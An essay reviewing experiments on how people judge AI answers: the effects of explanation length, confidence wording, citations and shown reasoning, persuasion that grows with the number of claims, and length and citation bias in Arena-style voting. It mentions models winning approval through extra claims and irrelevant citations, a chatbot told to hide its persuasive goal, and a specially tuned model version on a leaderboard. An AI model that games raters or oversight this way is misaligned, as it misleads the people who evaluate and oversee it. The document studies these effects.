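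Most participants also knew too little to judge the explanations on their merits. In the multiple-choice experiments, their own answers matched the AI's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right only 33% of the time.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy. This is plausible, but the long explanations also contained more reasons, so a participant who read every word and found the reasons convincing would have become more confident too. To separate these possibilities, an experiment would need explanations padded with words that add no reasons.

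### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The model's stated certainty also strongly affected people's confidence in its answers. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and this probability is a fairly good guide to whether its answer is right. For GPT-3.5, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.59 for people who read the model's ordinary explanations. If the model wrote "I am not sure" only when this probability was low, readers could therefore use the wording to spot doubtful answers.

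Steyvers and colleagues simulated this with the ratings they already had. For GPT-3.5, they kept only the ratings of "not sure" answers when the model's probability was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" answers when it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" answers when it was above 75%.

| | Calibration error, ordinary explanations | Calibration error, matched wording | AUC, ordinary explanations | AUC, matched wording |
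|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 points | 15.0 points | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 29.1 points | 22.5 points | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.5 points | 11.1 points | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The researchers picked the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings they used to test the remedy, which makes it look better than it would on new ratings. But when they averaged across every cut-off they tried, the GPT-3.5 results were still better than those for ordinary explanations. A bigger limitation is that no participant received a full set of answers with matched wording. People who used such a system for a while might learn to rely on the wording, or stop noticing it.

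The wording also changed the content of the explanations. To get an uncertain version, the researchers asked the model to explain why it wasn't sure, even when its answer was right. In one example, GPT-3.5 gave a bad reason to doubt its correct answer to a physics question, then named a different option as correct. Participants may therefore have lost confidence because of the explanation's content as well as its uncertain tone.

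Matched wording did not make participants' own answers more accurate, because learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. That matters less to a rater who only has to decide which answers to accept or send to an expert.

Showing a model's confidence may not always have much effect on how accurate its answers seem. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people judged chatbot answers about gardening, maths and medicine that came with various indicators of confidence. Whether the indicator was high or low explained less than 1% of the variation in how accurate the answers seemed. When participants later learned which answers were right, their trust fell more if they had seen high confidence, so an indicator that is often wrong may reduce trust in a chatbot.

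### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested the effect of sources as well as explanations. Their 308 participants answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with help from an invented AI called Theta. Each of Theta's answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to real and relevant web pages, both, or neither. Participants didn't know that Theta was wrong half the time.

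The table shows how often participants gave the correct answer.

| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone made people more likely to agree with Theta when it was right and less likely when it was wrong.

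The scores are low when Theta was wrong, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what participants would have guessed anyway.

Whether explanations or sources help people more depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right 50% of the time, and participants were correct 47.7% of the time with explanations alone and 52.6% with sources alone. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had responded in the same way, they would have been correct 72% of the time with explanations and 69% with sources. Explanations would still have led them to accept more errors, since they agreed with 83% of Theta's wrong answers when they had only an explanation and 68% when they had only sources.

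Explanations and sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. On a seven-point scale, their average confidence in their own answers rose from 4.9 with neither to 5.5 with an explanation and 5.4 with sources. The explanation reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65% to 28%. This could weaken oversight, because a follow-up question might have exposed the mistake.

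Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though the people who clicked may have been more careful in general. Kim and colleagues found that the links were all real and mostly accurate, so they were better than those a chatbot might supply. Links to irrelevant pages could make an answer look better supported to people who don't open them.

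Three of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers revealed the mistake by contradicting themselves. In one response, Theta said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share only about half. People answered correctly 30% of the time after reading a self-contradictory explanation and 17% of the time after reading a consistent one.

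Kim and colleagues didn't plant the contradictions, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons. A later study that also used Theta, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), found that inconsistent explanations made people less confident but had no reliable effect on their accuracy. Even in the first study, about 70% of people agreed with the self-contradictory answers. Still, someone who received only "yes" couldn't have noticed that the numbers didn't fit. Detail can help raters when it lets them test the conclusion, but most of the facts on the long Venus page don't let them do that.

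### One citation or five

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether people trust a chatbot's answers more with five citations than with one. Each of the 303 participants asked the chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers. Participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over its number.

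Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. People may treat a citation as a sign that an answer has some backing, and see little need for more. But the number of citations never changed for any one participant, so nobody could compare an answer that had five with an answer that had one, as people can when they vote between two answers.

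Participants checked a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that included citations, just under 10%. This overstates how much checking they did, because moving the mouse over a citation number counted as a check. Among people who saw five citations, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one. More citations may have made people more curious, or just made them more likely to move the mouse over one by accident.

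For some participants, Ding and colleagues replaced the citations with random ones taken from other people's questions. They say that citations raised trust even when random, but they estimated this increase at only about 0.13 points, compared with 0.39 for valid citations.

It is also unclear why people would trust random citations less if they never saw where they led. If people checked only a tenth of the answers, their trust in those answers would have had to fall by almost three points to explain the gap, but the answers with random citations that people checked still averaged 7.55.

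The two groups may have differed by chance. The analysis treated the ten ratings from each person as if they came from ten different people, which makes chance differences look more meaningful than they are. The same problem makes the main finding, that citations raise trust, less certain than the reported statistics suggest. The study also didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so it can't show whether the extra trust was a mistake.

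### Seeing the model's reasoning

Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and some chatbots show it to users in full or as a summary. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether seeing the reasoning helps people judge answers they can't check. High-school graduates each judged eight AI answers to problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

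There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the full reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, and arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
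| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted correct answers more often when they saw the full reasoning, and accepted wrong answers equally often with and without it. The reasoning therefore seems to have improved their judgment. Palod and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning makes people accept more answers, both correct and wrong, but their figures don't support this for wrong answers.

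Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four judgments in 100. The benefit of seeing arguments on both sides was about seven judgments in 100. With groups this small, either difference could easily be due to chance.

The participants also said whether the material had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't. But their judgments were correct less often when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%). People's sense that they have followed the reasoning may therefore be a poor sign that it is sound, though some may have called it helpful because they already believed the answer.

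*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that when people read reasoning with deliberate flaws, their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the AI's verdict. Missing steps were the hardest flaws to detect. A rater who checks only the steps on the page could approve every one and not notice that one is missing.

Explanations can also make people more confident that they understand the AI itself. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. They predicted first without an explanation and then with one. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700.

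The explanation always came in the second phase, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the material a second time. The average also combines cases where the explanation helped with cases where it did harm. People did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question, but some changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

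People can also become more confident without learning more in longer conversations. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) analysed 397 conversations in which people discussed political issues with a chatbot. When explanations made up a larger share of the chatbot's messages, people's confidence in their understanding rose more. More explanation was linked to greater knowledge gains only indirectly, through people's own engagement, which the researchers measured from signs of reasoning and doubt in people's messages. However, the researchers didn't control how much the chatbot explained, so people who were already becoming more confident might have prompted longer explanations.

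### Professional readers and longer material

Most of these participants were members of the public recruited online, but *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 professionals from fields such as finance, consulting and healthcare. The professionals judged 15 answers GPT-5 had written to critical-thinking questions. In seven of the answers, the researchers had left the reasoning unchanged but replaced the conclusion with a wrong one.

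The professionals caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium-length ones and 31% in long ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers give people enough reasoning to work with but don't overwhelm them. The evidence for this is thin because there were only seven wrong answers, an average of two or three per length. The researchers also didn't test the same answer at different lengths, so the errors in the medium-length answers may have been easier to find.

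The longest answer in that study was 150 words, and the long explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues were usually shorter than that. A rater may have to judge a report of several thousand words, and confidence may not keep rising up to that length. It might level off, as it seemed to with citations, or fall if the reader gets tired or suspicious.

The AI models were also much weaker than current ones. GPT-3.5 got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right, partly because the researchers chose many on which its confidence was low. Extra trust in a much more accurate AI is less likely to be a mistake, but raters may become less alert to its remaining errors.

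Steyvers and colleagues told participants in the trivia experiment not to look up the answers, and Kim and colleagues asked theirs not to search beyond the links provided. These restrictions help researchers study how people judge work they can't verify, but a rater with a search engine could look up the extra details.

Having a lot of text to consult doesn't necessarily make people worse at judging AI answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged AI answers about three articles. Those who could consult the full articles, which contained everything needed to check the answers, judged 85.7% correctly, compared with 83.1% for those who could see retrieved passages and 80.8% for those who had supporting information from an AI. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

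## Experiments on persuasion by number of claims

The AI answers in most of those experiments were only a paragraph or two long. A chatbot can make dozens of factual claims over several messages, and researchers who study political persuasion have counted those claims.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 42,357 British adults, some of whom took part more than once, discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

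Each model received one of eight instructions at random. One was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or draw out the person's views before arguing. The instruction to present plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Appealing to moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

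GPT-4o then counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Instructions that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, with each extra claim associated with another 0.30 points. The correlation across instructions was 0.77, but the 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the link could be anything from weak to nearly perfect. Across all the conditions, which also differed in the model and its training, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion.

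Something other than the number of claims must also affect persuasion. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies each time two open models responded. This made the models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only about one claim per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claim accounts for about a seventh of the gain.

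### More claims, and more false ones

About 81% of the claims in these experiments were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The instruction to use facts therefore about doubled the number of true claims people heard, from at most 8 to roughly 16, but more than quadrupled the number of false ones, from at most about 2 to roughly 10.

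The most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training moved opinions by 15.9 points. They made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them false, while the average condition made 5.6 claims, 16% of them false.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the conditions, the number of false claims also didn't predict more persuasion once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims.

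A newer model achieved a similar effect with far fewer errors. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave the same instruction to GPT-5.6 and had it discuss 60 of the same issues with 1,500 British adults. It made about 2.9 times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 experiments, and the same fact-checking method rated 95.7% of its claims accurate. Participants who received no warning about the chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points. The researchers had picked issues on which people were easy to persuade, so the size of this shift isn't directly comparable with the earlier results. Still, the experiment shows that a model can persuade people with many mostly true claims, which better fact-checking would do little to prevent.

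### Debaters against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), comes closer to testing the number of claims directly. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to persuade members of the public by text. The debaters chose the ten policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. The researchers instructed the AI models to use facts, and didn't tell the models' conversation partners whether they were talking to a human.

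AI moved opinions by 6.0 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour coaching sessions. These used a tool that showed how much each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement of 1.0 point was not statistically significant, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

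In the same experiment, some people talked to an AI whose replies the researchers had limited to roughly the length and speed of the coached debaters' replies. The measured difference in persuasion between this AI and the debaters was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
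| Debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |

(The debaters' claim counts are estimates. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies about 3 before and 4.5 after.)

### What the limit changed

The researchers assigned people to the restricted or unrestricted AI at random, so the limit must have caused the loss of 4.2 points. But besides reducing the number of claims, the limit made replies shorter and slower, and people had a minute and a half between messages to think of objections. They also found the restricted AI more human-like and less enjoyable to talk to. An experiment that isolated the effect of the number of claims would have to change only that number and keep the length and speed of replies the same.

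Other results suggest that information mattered most. Restricting the AI lowered people's ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only six or seven points. When Hackenburg and colleagues analyzed the number of claims and the number of words together, the number of claims was more strongly linked to persuasion.

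Across 13 conditions, covering different groups of humans and versions of AI, the average number of claims predicted the average amount of persuasion with an R² of 0.89. This means the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between the 13 averages. It would account for much less of the variation between individual people. The result is only a correlation, since nobody assigned the number of claims at random and the conditions differed in many other ways.

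The number of claims does not seem to explain all the differences in persuasiveness in the table. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Going from 12 claims to 37 gained the AI 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each doubling. At that rate, the restricted AI would have beaten the coached debaters by between three and four points. Perhaps the debaters made up the difference by choosing better arguments, or by sounding like people. The number of claims may explain differences in persuasiveness between AIs well, but differences between AI and humans less well.

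Even if claims do cause persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues' data can't separate three ways they say it might happen. Each claim might persuade people a little more. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, as the uninvolved students in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment seemed to. It can be reasonable to be persuaded in either of the first two ways, but it isn't reasonable to be persuaded by the number of arguments alone.

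### Did people notice the false claims?

The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did, with an R² of 0.75 instead of 0.89. If people had discounted false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. With only 13 averages, one or two unusual conditions might explain the gap, but accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion.

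After each conversation, people rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Some people may have noticed errors but taken them for honest mistakes, which this question would not have captured. But false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with the feeling of having learned a lot, which is harder to explain if people were spotting the errors.

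These people had no reason to check anything. Even if they worked as fast as the paid raters in the Google DeepMind study, they would need about an hour and a half to check 37 claims.

### Cutting the claims by a third

Another experiment gives some reason to doubt that the sheer number of claims matters. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had GPT-4 argue with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that a statement of the theory was true. Rating a statement this way is closer to a rater's task than giving an opinion on a policy.

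With the standard instructions, the AI made about 26 claims in 1,226 words, and belief fell by 10.9 points. When the researchers told it to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive, it made about 18 claims in 588 words, and belief fell by 13.8 points. When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The AI was therefore much less persuasive without facts, but the researchers detected no loss of persuasion when it made about a third fewer claims. The brief version mostly cut the friendly material and kept the evidence. Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than the volume of facts.

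The experiment was too small to settle this. If each doubling of the number of claims adds 2.6 points, as in the contest with the debaters, going from 26 claims to 18 should reduce persuasion by about 1.5 points. Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points. Their estimate for the brief version ranges from 1.5 points less effective to 6.9 points more effective, so the two studies are only just compatible.

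### From opinions to verdicts

Changing one's mind about a policy after hearing 30 true facts may be reasonable. Learning that a policy worked in three other countries, for example, is a good reason to support it more. Whether a policy is a good idea has no agreed correct answer, so these experiments can't measure calibration or discrimination. They show that more claims tend to go with larger changes of opinion, but not that people ended up further from the truth. In the conspiracy experiment, most people probably ended up closer to the truth.

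However, the AI in the political experiments argued for only one side, so people should have discounted its facts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether people do this when they know what the AI is trying to do. Telling people they were talking to an AI made no meaningful difference, since nearly all already knew. But when the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal, opinions moved by 6.3 points instead of 12.6. The chatbot made about two claims per message in both cases.

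How people respond to a given number of claims therefore depends a lot on why they think the claims are there. People who saw the instructions also rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, so some of the drop may have been annoyance at a hidden agenda rather than a careful discount for selected evidence. A judge in an AI debate knows that each side is arguing for an assigned answer, and might discount its claims in the same way. A rater reading an ordinary chatbot answer isn't given any such warning, even if the model learned in training to include whatever wins approval.

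Raters also tend to read a finished answer rather than hold a conversation, which should weaken the effect but not remove it. In the 2025 experiments, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, compared with about 9 for a conversation with it.

The persuasion faded over time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in their first three experiments for their opinions again, and 2,782 replied, typically ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. This is reassuring about politics, but it doesn't protect ratings, because raters score an answer within minutes of reading it.

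To test whether a large number of claims misleads raters, researchers would have to show them right and wrong answers with different numbers of claims and count how many wrong answers they accept. Steyvers and colleagues did something similar, but their long explanations were only about a hundred words. Nobody in the persuasion experiments had to judge whether an answer with 37 claims was right.

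## What votes on AI answers show about length and citations

Much like raters, visitors to public voting sites read two AI answers and choose one. The best-known site is Arena, which was first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a question and gets answers from two unnamed models. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that the site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes. Visitors don't need to know the right answer, and the site doesn't check their votes against one, so the votes can show what people prefer but not how often they accept a wrong answer.

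### Measuring the pull of length

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that started the site, separates the pull of length from the quality of the models by adding length to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + coefficient × length gap

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. The researchers find the strengths and the coefficient that best fit all the votes at once. Voters compare the same two models many times, and the difference in length between their answers varies from question to question. If a model wins more often than usual when its answer is longer than usual, the coefficient is positive.

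LMSYS measures the length gap between two answers by dividing the difference in their lengths by the sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) have a gap of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens have a gap of 0.33. LMSYS then normalises these gaps to compare length with other features. The post doesn't state the scale, but normalising usually means dividing by the standard deviation. One unit would then be a fairly typical length gap between two answers on the site, not a fixed number of words.

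In the 2024 votes, the coefficient for length was 0.249. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were all about 0.03 or less, so length mattered far more than formatting. When the researchers left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Answers with more lists are presumably longer too, so the coefficient for lists then included some of the effect of length. The coefficient for length could likewise include the effect of something else missing from the formula.

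### Citations that don't support the claim

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to models that search the web and cite what they find. They collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks from a site with users in 136 countries. The coefficient for length was 0.334. If two models are equally strong and their answers are one unit apart in length, the odds that the longer answer wins are e^0.334, or 1.4 to 1, so it should win about 58% of the time.

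That advantage is modest in a single vote but can matter a lot in a ranking. On the Elo scale that these sites use, 0.334 corresponds to 58 points. The first and sixth of the 12 models in the Search Arena ranking were only 55 points apart.

For factual lookups, such as who invented lambda calculus, the coefficient was 0.156, so the longer answer should win about 54% of the time. This was the smallest coefficient for any kind of question, as we might expect if people are less interested in extra detail when they ask for a single fact.

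Voters also tended to prefer answers with more citations, with a coefficient of 0.209. To test whether the quality of the citations mattered, Miroyan and colleagues took about 800 conversations, roughly 100 for each of eight kinds of question. They downloaded the cited pages and had an AI model judge whether each page supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim it was cited for. The coefficient was 0.285 for the number of supporting citations and 0.273 for the number of irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

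So voters seem to have given irrelevant citations almost as much credit as good ones. If they checked citations as rarely as the people in Ding and colleagues' chatbot experiment, they would seldom have noticed an irrelevant one. Some would also have been hard to spot, because the model had cited a loosely related page or drawn an inference slightly beyond its source.

This result is less certain than the one for length. The analysis covered only 800 conversations, which may have been too few to detect a real preference for supporting citations. Answers that make more claims also have room for more citations of every kind, so both coefficients may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers.

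Voters responded to which sites an answer cited. After adjusting for the number of citations, Miroyan and colleagues found that answers citing programming sites, community blogs and social media did slightly better, and answers citing Wikipedia did slightly worse. People can see the name of a site without opening the page, so this doesn't show that they read the sources. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia did worse because its articles are often too broad for the question or out of date for recent news.

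The votes also had little to do with accuracy on simple factual questions. Miroyan and colleagues tested ten of the models on 500 such questions, and all of them got between 89% and 93% right. A search version of GPT-4o mini got 91.2% right but won only 29% of its votes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6% right and won 67%. Only about a fifth of the visitors' questions were factual lookups, so the winning models may have been better at the rest. But someone who saw only the votes might have thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more reliable on facts.

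### When researchers vote

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar site for questions about scientific literature. The site collected more than 20,000 votes. The first voters were 102 researchers, mostly PhD students, who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training. The two models in each comparison worked from the same 30 extracts from papers and wrote in plain text, without headings, bold type or bullet points.

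The table shows the coefficients from the three sets of votes and the win rate each implies for an answer one unit ahead of an otherwise equal one.

| | LMSYS, general questions | Miroyan and colleagues, web search | Zhao and colleagues, scientific literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 (56%) | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |
| Number of citations | – | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Supporting citations | – | 0.285 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
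| Irrelevant citations | – | 0.273 (57%) | −0.154 (46%) |

The researchers who voted cared less about length and hardly at all about the number of citations, but they marked answers down for bad citations. The figures for supporting and irrelevant citations come from a random sample of 3,000 votes. Zhao and colleagues counted contradicting citations together with irrelevant ones, so the researchers might have objected mainly to papers that contradicted the answer and minded irrelevant ones less.

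### How the same votes can give different results

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and came to different conclusions about length and citations. It left out ties and pairs in which either answer had no citations. Its regression allowed for differences between models, subjects and types of question, and included five features of the answers at once: length, number of citations, variety of sources, age of sources, and how much of an answer's content was missing from the other answer.

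| One standard deviation more of | Change in win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | −3.5 points | −5.3 to −1.8 |
| Variety of sources | +1.8 points | +0.1 to +3.5 |
| Length | −1.2 points | −3.4 to +1.0 |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 points | +1.0 to +7.4 |

Neither the age of the sources nor the length of the answer made a clear difference, and the interval for length includes zero. But the coefficient of 0.141 from the original analysis implies a gain of about 3.5 points for the longer answer. The units aren't quite the same, but the two results are hard to reconcile unless the choice of features explains the gap.

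Suppose voters care only about how many useful points an answer makes, and longer answers usually make more. If a regression includes length but not the number of points, length will have a positive coefficient. If the researchers then add the number of points, the coefficient for length will fall to zero, because a longer answer that makes the same points has no advantage. The second regression comes closer to measuring length bias because it tests whether longer answers win when they add nothing new, not just whether they tend to win.

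The negative result for citations describes what happens when the number of citations goes up while their variety stays the same. Hou and colleagues measure variety by how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources, so ten citations to ten papers score high and ten citations to one paper score zero. An answer that adds citations without adding variety is mostly citing the same papers again, which voters may have found repetitive. An answer that gained a standard deviation in both number and variety would lose only about 1.8 points, so the finding doesn't mean that researchers dislike seeing more papers.

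Controlling for content may also hide part of the problem. The software that measured content compared the meaning of the two answers, but didn't check whether the extra content was relevant or true. It would count a paragraph about the Soviet probe on Venus as extra content, just as it would a good argument. Some of the 4.2 points could therefore be a reward for irrelevant detail. The analysis suggests that researchers don't reward extra words that say nothing new, but it doesn't show whether they reward extra claims too generously.

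A second set of votes gave the opposite result for length. In 169 comparisons by people with PhD-level training, one standard deviation more length was associated with a win rate 21.4 points higher, even after controlling for content. But all the comparisons were between the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression didn't control for which model wrote which answer. If one model usually wrote longer answers and was also better, the measured effect of length would partly reflect that model's quality. As in the first set, voters preferred more varied sources and fewer citations. They also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, a fault they could see without opening a paper.

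### Why the voters might differ

Expertise is the obvious explanation for the difference between SciArena and Search Arena, because a researcher who already knows a cited paper can tell at once that it doesn't support the claim. SciArena's voters also agreed with a second expert 82% of the time and with their own earlier votes 94% of the time, so they weren't choosing carelessly. They could still be wrong, though, because two experts can both prefer long answers.

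The kind of question can't explain why length had a smaller coefficient on SciArena than on Search Arena. On Search Arena, voters cared least about length when they wanted a single fact. Researchers on SciArena mostly asked for explanations of concepts, or about the state of a field or its unsolved problems. Based on the kind of question alone, length should have had a larger coefficient on SciArena.

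The scale might partly explain SciArena's smaller coefficient for length. The researchers normalise the gaps in length on each site separately, so one unit is a smaller difference on a site where the answers are more similar in length. SciArena gave both models the same extracts and the same instructions on format, which may have made their answers more similar in length. Its voters could then prefer longer answers as much as voters on other sites do and still produce a smaller coefficient.

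Access to sources may also matter. Hou and colleagues note that SciArena voters could consult the cited sources. Search Arena visitors had web links, but a researcher may find it quicker to check a short extract from a paper than a long web page. A search system had already picked SciArena's shared extracts for relevance, so an irrelevant citation there may often have meant that the model had misused a paper. To separate the effects of expertise and access, researchers would have to show the same pairs of answers to experts and non-experts, with and without the sources.

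On both sites, voters may prefer longer answers with more citations partly because those answers are better. Zhao and colleagues studied 200 votes comparing OpenAI's o3, the top model on SciArena, with other leading models. They concluded that o3 explained the cited papers in more detail and covered more material. In one example, both models described how the number of meanings per word grows in children's speech, but only o3 explained how the study had measured it, which would help a researcher judge the finding.

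The same example shows how detail can draw attention away from accuracy. The two answers cited the same paper but gave different ages at which this growth slows, about 31 months and near 32. The difference may just be due to rounding, but the analysis praises o3's extra detail and doesn't mention the discrepancy.

Another test on Search Arena's parent site gives some evidence that better information can win votes without visible citations. Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, and hid the citations. The two versions did about equally well overall, with 143 votes for search, 156 for no search and 245 ties, but voters significantly preferred the version with search on factual lookups. When citations are visible, some of the votes that seem due to them may therefore be due to better information.

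### Rankings adjusted for style

LMSYS measured the effect of length on votes mainly to correct its rankings. The adjusted ranking uses only the regression's estimates of the models' strengths and leaves out the effects of length and formatting. In 2024 this moved Grok-2 mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Other sites have adopted the method. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and how long each answer took to load.

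An adjustment like this can remove credit for real quality. Suppose one model works through maths problems step by step while another states only the result. The first model's answers are one unit longer on average, and it wins 58% of the votes because people can follow its reasoning. If the length coefficient is 0.334, the adjusted ranking will put the two models level, because it attributes the first model's whole advantage to length. LMSYS acknowledges this danger, giving step-by-step reasoning as an example of something that could make an answer both longer and better. The group hoped to run randomised trials of length, which would avoid the problem.

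The adjustment can also leave bias in. It doesn't account for the number of claims in an answer, so a model that fits twice as many doubtful claims into the same number of words would keep any advantage it got from them. It also doesn't account for accuracy, so errors that voters don't notice won't lower a model's adjusted ranking.

Using a single coefficient also assumes that everyone has the same taste. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) found that voters on LMArena differ mainly over style, including how wordy an answer is. An adjustment based on the average voter will correct too little for someone who prefers short answers.

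Tone also affects votes. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji count and tone to the formula. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. A feature that looks like pure style can therefore be what the visitor asked for.

### The dispute over Llama 4

On 5 April 2025, Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, enough for second place. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users noticed that the downloadable version did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that LMArena voters had seen.

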